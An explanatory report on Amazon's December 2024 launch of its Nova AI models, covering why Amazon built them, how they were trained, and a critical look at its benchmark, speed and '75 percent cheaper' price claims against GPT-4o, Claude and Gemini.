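# Amazon's launch of the Nova AI models in December 2024

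## What did Amazon launch, and why did it build its own models?

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon introduced on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, the yearly conference that its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds in Las Vegas. Of the six models, Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier produce text, Canvas produces images, and Reel produces short videos. Amazon calls them foundation models, meaning large models, trained on broad data, that customers can put to many uses. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, presented them on stage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon introduces Nova family of multimodal AI foundation models* (2024). All but Premier, which was still in training, went on sale that day.

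Newer systems have long since replaced the rivals that Amazon compared Nova with, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amazon's own latest model is Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026 with weights that anyone can download (Amazon, 2026).

### Amazon before Nova

AWS rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. One of its products, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers. A customer's program sends Bedrock a request that names a model, and Bedrock returns that model's output. The models share a programming interface, so a customer can try several without building a new connection for each.

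Before Nova, customers used Amazon's AI services mainly for other firms' models. AFP's *Amazon unveils its Nova collection of AI models* (2024) describes Amazon's AI business on AWS in that period as mostly providing access to models. Amazon also had models of its own. Jassy announced the first, Titan, in a letter to shareholders in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), five months after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush into the field. But customers came to Bedrock for Claude, made by the start-up Anthropic, and by November 2024 tens of thousands of them were running Anthropic's models there, by Amazon's count.

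Amazon gave the job of closing the gap to a new group called Amazon Artificial General Intelligence (AGI is the usual term for AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). Rohit Prasad, previously chief scientist of the voice assistant Alexa, led the group and reported directly to Jassy. He formed it in the summer of 2023 by bringing over about 8,000 of the 10,000 people who had worked under him at Alexa, a former senior Alexa employee told The Information. Several dozen people from the start-up Adept joined later. Prasad ran the group until the end of 2025, when Jassy put the AWS executive Peter DeSantis in charge of a larger unit (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*). That unit combined the AGI team with Amazon's chipmaking and quantum computing work, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech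 Rivals* (2025).

In November 2023, two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the group was building a model codenamed Olympus with 2 trillion parameters (Hu, 2023, *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*). Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Press reports at the time put GPT-4, then one of the best models available, at 1 trillion. Hu described Titan as a smaller, earlier effort. Amazon declined to comment.

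A second round of leaks came in the week before re:Invent. The Information reported that Amazon had a model that could process images and video as well as text, and could search a video archive for scenes such as a winning basketball shot. Reuters' *Amazon develops video AI model, The Information reports* (2024) called the model Olympus. According to The Decoder's *Amazon develops video-focused AI system "Olympus" to compete with rivals*, people familiar with the project said the emphasis on video was meant to make up for weaker text processing and problem solving than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

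An update to theCUBE Research's *Reinventing AI* says its analysts confirmed that Nova was the result of the Olympus project, but doesn't explain how they confirmed it. The report had first judged that the two were probably separate. Amazon has never given the figure of 2 trillion parameters for any Nova model, and the figure may describe a plan, an abandoned training run or an unreleased model.

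### The six models

Amazon divided the Nova models into two groups. The "understanding models" (Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier) answer in text, and the "creative models" (Canvas and Reel) produce images or video. Micro accepts only text, while the other five are multimodal, meaning they handle more than one kind of data.

| Model | Input | Output | Context window | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
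| Micro | Text | Text | 128,000 tokens | Summaries, translation, sorting documents, chat, simple mathematics and coding |
| Lite | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens | Live customer service, document analysis, questions about images |
| Pro | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens | Multi-step tasks with outside tools, financial documents, video analysis |
| Premier (in training) | Text, images, video | Text | Not announced | Complex reasoning, teaching smaller models |
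| Canvas | Text, images | Images | Not applicable | Product and advertising pictures, image editing |
| Reel | Text, images | Six-second video | Not applicable | Advertising, marketing, training clips |

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write, and sellers bill by the token. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models*, Pro's 300,000-token window could hold more than 15,000 lines of code or up to 30 minutes of video in a single request. Nova did not process the video's audio. This mattered little for a football clip, but a customer with a recorded interview would have had to supply a transcript.

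Amazon advertised Micro, Lite and Pro as supporting over 200 languages. Training emphasized fifteen of them: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Dutch, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Simplified Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The published translation tests cover only those fifteen, so the figure of 200 is a better description of the training data than of demonstrated skill. Canvas and Reel accepted prompts only in English.

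Amazon pitched Pro mainly for "agentic" work, in which a model breaks a task into steps, chooses and calls outside tools, and uses the results to continue. Business customers could also adapt the models through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's own examples, so a law firm could teach Nova its terminology. Distillation trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Amazon presented Premier as the best "teacher" for distillation and aimed to release it in the first quarter of 2025. Until then, customers had to use Pro as the teacher for Micro and Lite.

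Amazon based its quality claims for the three finished understanding models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. It compared price and speed within "intelligence classes", its own groupings of models with similar ability. When it counted how often a Nova model did as well as a rival, it treated two scores as equal if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. A confidence interval is a range around a score that shows how much the score could vary due to chance in the choice of questions.

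### How Amazon made the text models

Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), gives the fullest account of the training. Micro, Lite and Pro are all transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer uses the surrounding tokens to determine each token's meaning. Amazon trained the three models in four stages.

1. **Pretraining.** The models learned general patterns from a large mixture of text in many languages and other kinds of data. Amazon drew on licensed material, its own data, open-source collections and publicly available data. In this stage a language model normally learns by predicting the next token, over and over.
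2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow orders. Amazon therefore trained the models on pairs of an instruction and a good response, some of which included images or other media.
3. **A reward model.** People compared answers and marked which they preferred. From these judgements Amazon trained a separate model to give any answer a score that stands in for human approval. It added another reward model specifically for its responsible-AI goals.
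4. **Preference training.** Amazon then adjusted the Nova models towards answers that people prefer, with methods including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

The two methods in the last stage, PPO and DPO, both make preferred answers more likely. In PPO, the model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing abruptly to favour answers that the reward model scores too highly. DPO doesn't use a reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far from it.

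Amazon went through the fine-tuning stages repeatedly. Between rounds, its staff and outside firms red-teamed the models, deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully in order to find faults before users did. Amazon then collected examples similar to the failures for the next round of training.

### How Canvas and Reel turn noise into pictures

The creative models work by latent diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it little by little until a picture is left. "Latent" means that this happens on a compressed version of the picture rather than on its pixels.

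A variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, does the compression. An encoder reduces an image to a much smaller set of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. During training, a diffusion model typically receives latent variables with added noise and learns to remove the noise. When a customer types a prompt, a text encoder converts it into tokens. The system then draws random latent variables from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which at first don't represent anything. The diffusion model removes noise from them in repeated steps, using the tokens to guide each step, and the decoder turns the result into an image.

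Reel does the same for video frames. Its clips ran for six seconds at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 1280 by 720 pixels. Each clip therefore had 144 frames and about 133 million pixels, which is a good reason to work on compressed data. Even with compression, a clip took a few minutes to generate. Users could supply a starting image and ask for more than 20 camera movements in plain words, such as "dolly forward". Canvas produced images of up to 4.2 million pixels. It could also repaint part of a picture, extend it beyond its edges or remove the background. Users could select the part to repaint with a description as short as "shirt".

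### Hardware, and what Amazon kept back

Amazon trained Nova on its own Trainium1 chips and on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Engineers ran parallel training jobs on the Trainium and Nvidia clusters to check that both produced models that performed equally well. The comparison mattered commercially well beyond Nova because Amazon wanted customers to rent Trainium instead of Nvidia's chips. The engineers also cut the average time to restart an interrupted job on Trainium to 6.5 minutes, against a target of nine.

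The Nova technical report gives many details, but it omits the models' parameter counts, the total amount of training data and its breakdown by source, and the number of chips and amount of computing power used to train each model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Nova's low prices came from small models, efficient engineering or a thin profit margin.

### Why build models after investing $8 billion in Anthropic?

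On 22 November 2024, eleven days before the launch, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, doubling its total to $8 billion (Associated Press, *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic*, 2024). Anthropic said Amazon remained a minority investor. In return, Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner and agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips. So Amazon already had a stake in a leading AI developer, a supply of its models and a large customer for its Trainium chips.

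Jassy gave the official reasoning in his keynote, as three lessons from Amazon's own use of generative AI. The company had built or was building about 1,000 generative AI applications. His first lesson was that the cost of computing "really matters" as an application grows. The second was that a good model is not enough to make a good application. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he said an application also needs guardrails, fluent messages, a well-designed interface and quick responses. Two days later, in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy reveals AWS' strategy* (2024), he said developers with a good model often think they are finished when they are only about 70% of the way there.

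The third lesson was that Amazon's teams wanted different models. Jassy had expected them to settle on Claude, and many did use it, but others chose Meta's Llama, models from the French firm Mistral, or Amazon's own. "There is never going to be one tool to rule the world," he said.

These lessons are a decent reason to sell a cheap, fast model, and Amazon did price Nova far below the leading models on Bedrock. They are a less convincing reason for Amazon to build its own, because Bedrock's customers could already choose Llama and Mistral models, and Amazon could improve an interface no matter who trained the model behind it.

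In *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, Goldman (2024) asked Prasad why Amazon didn't have Anthropic build the models. He pointed to "urgent" needs inside Amazon, such as generating video, which to the best of his knowledge Anthropic did not offer. The Prime Video streaming service wanted to produce recaps of whole seasons, which requires a model that understands video, and Amazon's advertising business wanted to generate video. According to the technical report, Lite and Pro were the first models on Bedrock that could take video as input, which supports part of his explanation. Amazon also reported that brands using its creative tools advertised five times more products on average, though brands that were already expanding their advertising may have been more likely to try the tools.

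Prasad's answer explains Reel and the video skills of Lite and Pro well, but it cannot explain Micro, which handles only text and did work that Anthropic's smaller models could already do. A motive that Amazon's executives did not mention, reducing dependence on outside suppliers, explains Micro better. The Information had described the new model as a way to depend less on Anthropic, and Goldman also concluded that Amazon did not want to be beholden to any outside supplier, partly because that would make it harder to push prices down. Hu's sources had given a simpler commercial reason a year earlier: Amazon believed that good models of its own would make AWS more attractive to business customers.

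The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Goldman quotes, thought AWS was following its usual strategy. AWS offers a wide choice of processors and databases, including cheap ones of its own, and was now doing the same with models, betting that AI would become a commodity. On that view, Nova did not have to beat Claude. theCUBE Research expected customers to keep favouring Anthropic for the most demanding work and to use Nova for specific jobs, and Amazon stood to earn money from both.

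## How did Nova score against GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini?

Amazon summed up its benchmark results by counting the tests on which each Nova model was "equal or better" than a rival. Pro met this standard on most tests against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its October 2024 version, Pro met it on fewer than half. Amazon gave these counts in its press release:

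| Nova model | Rival | "Equal or better" |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | GPT-4o | 17 of 20 |
| Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 of 21 |
| Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 of 20 |
| Lite | GPT-4o mini | 17 of 19 |
| Lite | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 17 of 21 |
| Lite | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 of 12 |
| Micro | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 12 of 12 |
| Micro | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 11 |

Lite's 17 of 21 almost certainly refers to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger Google model than Flash-8B. Jassy named Flash when he gave the same count on stage, according to The Letter Two's *Amazon Nova* (2024). In Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Lite scored higher than Flash-8B on every test that both models took, so a comparison with Flash-8B would have shown no losses.

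### What "equal" meant

Amazon put its rule about overlapping 95% confidence intervals in a footnote to the press release. For tests that mark each answer right or wrong, it calculated the interval with a standard formula:

CI = 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

Here S is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. The interval runs from S − CI to S + CI. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

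The rule could discount a gap of several percentage points on GPQA, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who have or are pursuing PhDs in those fields. Its main set has 448 questions, and Pro answered 46.9% correctly. The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.469 × 0.531/448), or about 4.6 percentage points, so Pro's interval ran from 42.3% to 51.5%.

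- **GPT-4o** scored 48.4. A gap of 1.5 points on a test of this size means nothing, and "equal" is a fair description.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro** scored 55.1, with an interval from 50.5 to 59.7. The bottom of that interval lies one point below the top of Pro's, so the rule makes the models equal, although Gemini was 8.2 points ahead and got about 37 more questions right.
- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** scored 58.0. Its interval began at 53.4, above the top of Pro's, so Claude won outright.

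Gemini's 8.2-point lead over Nova Pro is statistically significant under an ordinary test of two independent scores. Each score has a margin of error of 4.6 points, but chance is unlikely to push one score far down and the other far up at the same time. Statisticians therefore take the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(4.6² + 4.6²), instead of adding the margins to get 9.2. The result is about 6.5 points, which is less than Gemini's lead. Since the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would usually be more sensitive.

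The rule is most forgiving on small or noisy tests. On SQuALITY, where models summarize literary stories to answer a question, Pro scored 19.8 ±8.7 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.4 ±7.5. Those intervals overlap widely, so Pro's higher score did not count as a win under the rule.

"Equal or better" also counts every tie in favor of both models. The technical report gives scores for both Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 tests, excluding translation. If the higher score counts as a win where Amazon gave no confidence interval, Pro won five, Claude won six, and nine were ties. Amazon could have advertised Pro as equal or better on 14 tests, and Anthropic could have claimed the same for Claude on 15.

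Amazon claimed only nine, fewer than its own rule allowed against its strongest rival. The same method exactly reproduces Amazon's counts for Lite against GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku if translation counts as one test. Amazon may have had different scores for Claude in December 2024, or a different list of tests. It was still using the phrase "equal or better" for Nova 2, its second generation of models. Its announcement described Nova 2 Pro as equal or better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks.

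### Where Pro led and where it trailed

The counts weight narrow and large wins equally, so the scores are more informative. Higher scores are better throughout this table.

| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 85.9 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 46.9 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 58.0 |
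| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 61.7 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 89.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 93.7 |
| BFCL | Calling outside tools | 68.4 | 68.9 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| LVBench | Questions about long videos | 41.6 | 30.8 | 33.1 | No score |
| GroundUI-1K | Locating items on a screen | 81.4 | 13.4 | 35.2 | 16.3 |

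Compared with its rivals, Pro was weakest at knowledge and reasoning. Claude beat it on all five academic and coding tests at the top of the table, and Gemini led it by almost ten points in mathematics. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, Pro scored 86.9 and Claude scored 93.2. The gap on HumanEval is less certain because that coding test has only 164 problems, some no harder than simple interview questions for programmers.

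Pro did better at work with documents, the kind of job Amazon was selling it for. On FinQA, which requires calculations from companies' earnings reports, it scored 77.2, almost the same as Claude (77.3) and ahead of Gemini (74.4) and GPT-4o (71.1). It scored highest of the four on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as using a keyword three times, but beat Gemini by only 0.4 points. Pro, GPT-4o and Gemini were within half a point of one another on one of the two measures of translation into the 14 non-English languages tested, with Claude slightly behind.

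Amazon also said that Pro excelled on CRAG, a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search. Pro got 50.3% of the questions right, behind GPT-4o's 52.0% and Claude's 52.6%. The gaps are small enough that all three models count as equal under Amazon's rule, but "excelled" overstates Pro's result. Amazon used another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to grade the answers.

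#### Tool use

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can pick the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs correctly. Amazon took these scores from the leaderboard as of 17 November 2024. Pro almost matched GPT-4o overall, but the two tended to make different errors. When a suitable function was available, Pro detected this in 95.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 63.4%. When no function was suitable, GPT-4o correctly avoided calling one in 82.9% of cases, compared with 65.1% for Pro and 49.1% for Lite.

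A company building an agent would care about that second figure, because a model that calls a function it shouldn't may book, delete or pay for something nobody requested, while an overly cautious model just fails to help. Longer exchanges were difficult for every model. Pro and GPT-4o each got about 45% of the multi-turn tasks right, and Micro got 15.5%.

#### Video and screens

Pro's most convincing lead was in video. LVBench has 1,549 questions about 99 YouTube videos, including television series, sport and surveillance footage. Pro was 8.5 points ahead of Gemini and 10.8 ahead of GPT-4o, well beyond the confidence intervals, though it got more than half the questions wrong. On VATEX, which rates one-sentence captions for clips of about ten seconds, Pro scored 77.8 and Gemini 64.6. But on EgoSchema, another test with longer videos, Pro, Gemini and GPT-4o were within 0.1 points of one another.

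Nova Pro answered 81.4% of the 1,000 samples in GroundUI-1K correctly, and GPT-4o answered 13.4% correctly. In each sample, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and has to give the position of the right button or field. The answer is correct if the point falls inside that item's borders.

A likely reason is specialized training. *ProBench* (2025), a later study of models that operate apps, found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet often failed because they couldn't produce accurate coordinates. It attributes this weakness, common among commercial models, to a lack of interface data in their early training. GPT-4o was evidently much better at understanding a web page than at pointing to a spot on one. On VisualWebBench, which tests seven web skills, Pro scored 79.7 and GPT-4o 77.5. For tasks that involve choosing an item on the page, this benchmark labels the candidates so that a model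 can answer with a letter instead of coordinates.

The rival scores on GroundUI-1K were also old. *AgentStudio* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reports the same scores for GPT-4o (13.4) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (35.2), both from versions that OpenAI and Google had since updated. Amazon labelled its Claude score of 16.3 as the October version's. That label may be wrong, because Amazon did not mark the score as its own measurement and *AgentStudio* reports a similar 17.3 for the June version.

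Pro led in 2024, but specialized training has since made this skill common. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 97.5% for its 27-billion-parameter model on ScreenSpot-V2, a different test of the same ability. Amazon also moved to harder general tests in its technical report for Nova 2, using MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which are harder versions of two tests in the table, and problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

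### How fair were the comparisons?

Amazon used rivals' highest published scores where it could find them and measured many of the others itself after it finished training Nova. AWS acknowledged mixing the two when it added the benchmark tables to its launch post in April 2025. Using published scores protects rivals from careless testing by a competitor, but it also means the models were often tested with different prompts.

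Some differences in prompting favoured Nova. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, Amazon gave its models six sample questions with the reasoning written out, while the rivals' scores came from prompts with three samples. Pro beat GPT-4o there by two points, which the extra samples could plausibly explain. The rivals had the advantage on other tests. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, they had 25 samples and Nova had none. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, every model except Nova reasoned step by step before answering, but Pro still beat GPT-4o by 89.2 to 85.7.

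Amazon also used different versions of the rival models in different tests. The BFCL score for Claude came from the June version, although Amazon's main comparison was with the October version. For LVBench, Amazon used an older Gemini 1.5 Pro than in the text tests, and for MMMU it used GPT-4o's original May release. Newer versions might have done better, so Nova Pro's leads over those models are less secure than they look.

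Amazon's own measurements also deserve some caution. The GPQA scores it measured for all three rivals did not favour its own model. But it also measured Claude at 61.7 on TextVQA, a test of reading words in photographs, where Pro scored 81.5. Claude's published score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, was 94.2, slightly above Pro's. A model that reads documents so well seems unlikely to be that bad at reading signs and labels. The TextVQA prompt, which required a single word or phrase, may have partly caused the low score.

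### Was Nova the fastest?

Amazon's claims about the models' speed varied in strength on the same day. On stage, Jassy called them "the fastest models that you'll see with respect to latency", according to The Letter Two. In the press release, Amazon called Micro, Lite and Pro the fastest "in their respective intelligence classes in Amazon Bedrock". AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described them only as "among the fastest" in their classes.

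The restriction to Bedrock mattered because customers could not get GPT-4o or Gemini there. Amazon's technical report includes output speeds from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dated 29 November 2024:

| Nova model | Tokens per second | Rivals on Bedrock | Rivals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 100 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57; Llama 3.2 90B 40 | GPT-4o 163; Gemini 1.5 Pro 58 |
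| Lite | 157 | Claude 3.5 Haiku 64; Llama 3.2 11B 124 | GPT-4o mini 113; Gemini 1.5 Flash 190 |
| Micro | 210 | Llama 3.1 8B 157 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B 283 |

The claim therefore holds against these rivals within Bedrock, but each Nova model had a faster competitor outside it. At these rates, Pro would take five seconds to write a 500-token answer, GPT-4o about three and Claude almost nine, not counting the wait for the first token. Amazon also advertised Micro's 210 tokens per second as "industry-leading" in a sentence that didn't mention Bedrock, although its own report lists Flash-8B at 283.

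*Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives slightly different figures of 95 tokens per second for Pro and 115 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is still faster. The article is unlikely to be biased against Amazon, because DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.

Jassy's claim was about latency, though, the delay a user experiences, and tokens per second measure only part of that. For short outputs, the wait before the first token can matter more. The BFCL results give his claim some support. Pro averaged 1.0 seconds per request, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o, 3.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.9 for Claude. Lite and Micro were faster still, at 0.6 and 0.5 seconds. Pro was therefore quick at the short tool calls Amazon had in mind, but slower than GPT-4o at writing long text.

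### Blind tests of Canvas and Reel

Amazon hired an outside firm to have people compare images, since an image can't be scored against a correct answer. The Canvas comparisons used about 1,000 prompts covering people, landscapes, interiors and artistic themes. Canvas and a rival each made an image from the same prompt, and raters saw the two in random order without knowing which model made each. They chose the image they preferred overall, which Amazon called image quality, and the one that followed the prompt better.

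Reel's test had about 700 prompts, many of which called for specific camera or subject movements. Three people judged each pair of videos and the majority decided. Expert raters checked 5–10% of each batch of judgements. "Quality" covered the look of the frames, the smoothness of the motion and the match with the prompt. "Consistency" meant that people, objects and backgrounds kept their shape and size throughout the clip.

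The last column below estimates the 95% margin of error for Nova's lead, calculated as 1.96 × √((W + L − (W − L)²)/N), where W and L are the shares of wins and losses. The calculation assumes one independent verdict per prompt. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Lead | Chance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas and DALL-E 3: quality | 54.5 | 6.4 | 39.1 | 15.4 | ±5.9 |
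| Canvas and DALL-E 3: following the prompt | 39.4 | 22.5 | 38.1 | 1.3 | ±5.5 |
| Canvas and Imagen 3: quality | 48.2 | 5.3 | 46.5 | 1.7 | ±6.0 |
| Canvas and Imagen 3: following the prompt | 38.4 | 28.1 | 33.5 | 4.9 | ±5.2 |
| Reel and Runway Gen-3 Alpha: quality | 56.4 | 9.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | ±6.8 |
| Reel and Runway Gen-3 Alpha: consistency | 67.0 | 9.1 | 23.9 | 43.1 | ±6.3 |
| Reel and Luma 1.6: quality | 51.1 | 3.4 | 45.5 | 5.6 | ±7.3 |
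| Reel and Luma 1.6: consistency | 74.7 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 54.5 | ±6.0 |

Canvas clearly made more attractive images than OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Its 1.7-point lead in quality over Google's Imagen 3 could easily be due to chance. Canvas had no clear lead over either model in following prompts.

Amazon dropped any prompt that either model's safety filter had blocked, so the win rates compare only actual pictures and don't reflect how often a model refuses harmless requests. Amazon also claimed in its press release that people preferred Canvas to Stable Diffusion, but the technical report compares those two only on automated scores. ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, gave Canvas 1.250 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 1.082. TIFA, which uses software to answer questions about a picture and check that it contains what the prompt asked for, gave them nearly equal scores of 0.897 and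 0.891.

Reel's results were stronger. It beat Runway's Gen-3 Alpha on both quality and consistency, and its lead over Luma 1.6 in consistency was the largest in either test. On quality, raters were much more evenly split between Reel and Luma. Consistency is easier to achieve in a clip with little movement, so the quality scores are probably a better guide to which video a customer would choose.

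## What did the models cost, how were they sold, and what safeguards came with them?

Amazon charged for its text models by the token, and the tokens a model wrote cost four times as much as those a customer sent in. In *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) converted Amazon's prices per 1,000 tokens into the usual prices per million and compared them with rivals' prices. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* adds a price for Meta's Llama.

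The last two columns below apply those 2024 prices to one job of 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. A company would use about that much to turn 5,000 2,000-token documents into 400-token summaries. With Nova Pro, the job would cost 10 × $0.80 + 2 × $3.20 = $14.40.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job | Saving with Nova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Pro** | $0.80 | $3.20 | $14.40 | |
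| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.25 | $5.00 | $22.50 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $45.00 | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 76% |
| **Nova Lite** | $0.06 | $0.24 | $1.08 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 | $0.30 | $1.35 | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.70 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4.00 | $16.00 | 93% |
| **Nova Micro** | $0.035 | $0.14 | $0.63 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.0375 | $0.15 | $0.68 | 7% |
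| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.20 | 48% |

Pro, the best Nova model on sale at launch, cost slightly less than Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. Google was the closest competitor on price at every size.

### Was Nova "at least 75 percent less expensive"?

In its press release, Amazon described Micro, Lite and Pro as "at least 75 percent less expensive" than the best-performing models in their intelligence classes in Amazon Bedrock. Pro cost 76% less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the job above. The saving was below 75% against GPT-4o and far below it against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Amazon's claim did not cover those two models because Bedrock did not sell them.

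Even against Claude, the result depends on the job. Pro's discount was 73% on input tokens and 79% on output tokens. If r is the number of tokens a model writes for each one it reads, Pro is at least 75% cheaper when

0.80 + 3.20r ≤ 0.25 × (3 + 15r)

This works out to r ≥ 1/11, or at least one token written for every 11 read. Jobs with long documents and short answers fall below that. Willison used Pro to convert a budget request from DARPA, the US defence research agency, into a simpler text format. Pro read 176,386 tokens and wrote 4,283, which cost 15.5 cents. Claude would have cost 59.3 cents for the same token counts. The saving of 74% was slightly below the minimum Amazon claimed, though a buyer would hardly notice the difference.

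Lite passed easily against Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Micro is harder to check. Of the two rivals Amazon named for it, only Llama 3.1 8B was on Bedrock. At the Llama price in the table, Micro saved 48% but cost more for output. Many companies sold access to Llama, though, and the article doesn't say which one's price it used, so Bedrock's price may have been higher.

Accounts of the price claim soon left out its restriction to Bedrock. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon claimed the models were 75% cheaper than top-performing industry competitors. Computer Weekly's *AWS unveils new generative AI models* reported that Jassy himself described them as about 75% less expensive than comparable models. Anyone using these figures to choose between Nova and GPT-4o or Gemini would have expected too large a saving.

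When Amazon extended Nova to Europe and Asia Pacific in February 2025, it limited the 75% figure to customers using AWS's US regions. Bedrock's prices can vary a good deal by location. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page listed one Mistral model at $0.50 per million input tokens in the US and $0.78 in London. By then Bedrock also sold OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so the claim as worded in 2024 would now have to hold against those models too.

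### Why token prices can mislead

Price per token isn't a fair comparison when models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They usually do, because each developer builds its own tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. Willison warned that the counts could differ especially when a request includes images or video.

If Nova's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than Claude's for the job in the table, Pro's bill would rise to $17.28 and its saving would fall from 76% to 71%. An increase of just over 4% would bring the saving below the claimed 75%. Pro would have needed 56% more tokens than Gemini 1.5 Pro before it cost more.

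The cost of a request also depends on the length of the answer. Willison asked Lite and Pro to describe the same photograph of pelicans. The input was 1,668 tokens for both, but Lite produced 148 tokens and Pro produced 305. Lite's answer cost 0.0136 cents and Pro's cost 0.231 cents, 17 times as much. Willison calculated that describing all 67,771 pictures in his photo library would cost $9.21 at Lite's price.

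Amazon charged $0.04 for a Canvas image of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and $0.08 for one of up to 2,048 by 2,048, while OpenAI charged $0.04 to $0.12 for a DALL-E 3 image. Reel cost $0.08 per second of video, or $0.48 for a six-second clip. A clip of the same length cost about $0.58 with Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and $0.72 with Kling 1.5 on those companies' standard monthly plans, and more if the subscriber didn't use up the monthly allowance.

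### Getting access through Bedrock

At launch, AWS sold Nova only through Amazon Bedrock and charged customers by usage. All five finished models ran in AWS's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres in one area. Customers in the Oregon and Ohio regions could also use Micro, Lite and Pro through cross-region inference, which lets Bedrock process a request in a different region from the one that received it. European companies that had to keep their data in Europe couldn't use Nova until AWS expanded its availability in February 2025.

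Customers first had to request access to the models in the Bedrock console, the website for managing the service. AWS approved Nova requests instantly, and customers could then try the models in a chat window. Using them from a program was harder. Willison got stuck until another developer, Nils Durner, sent him a list of 17 steps, which included creating a user account in AWS's permission system, writing a policy that let the account use Bedrock, attaching the policy and generating a pair of keys. Willison called the process "horrifyingly difficult" and thought fixing it would noticeably improve Amazon's profits.

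The complaint applies mostly to newcomers. Willison noted that people who had already set up AWS's command-line tools might be able to skip most of the work, and large companies want detailed control over who can run what. But Nova's prices might attract developers who want a cheap model for a small project, and they had to do all the setup work.

Amazon later opened a second channel, the website nova.amazon.com, with different privacy rules. Amazon described both policies in its answers for the *Amazon Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores what the company discloses. Bedrock does not store customers' prompts or the models' answers, or use them to train AWS models. On the website, Amazon keeps users' interactions and may use them to improve its services, including its AI models.

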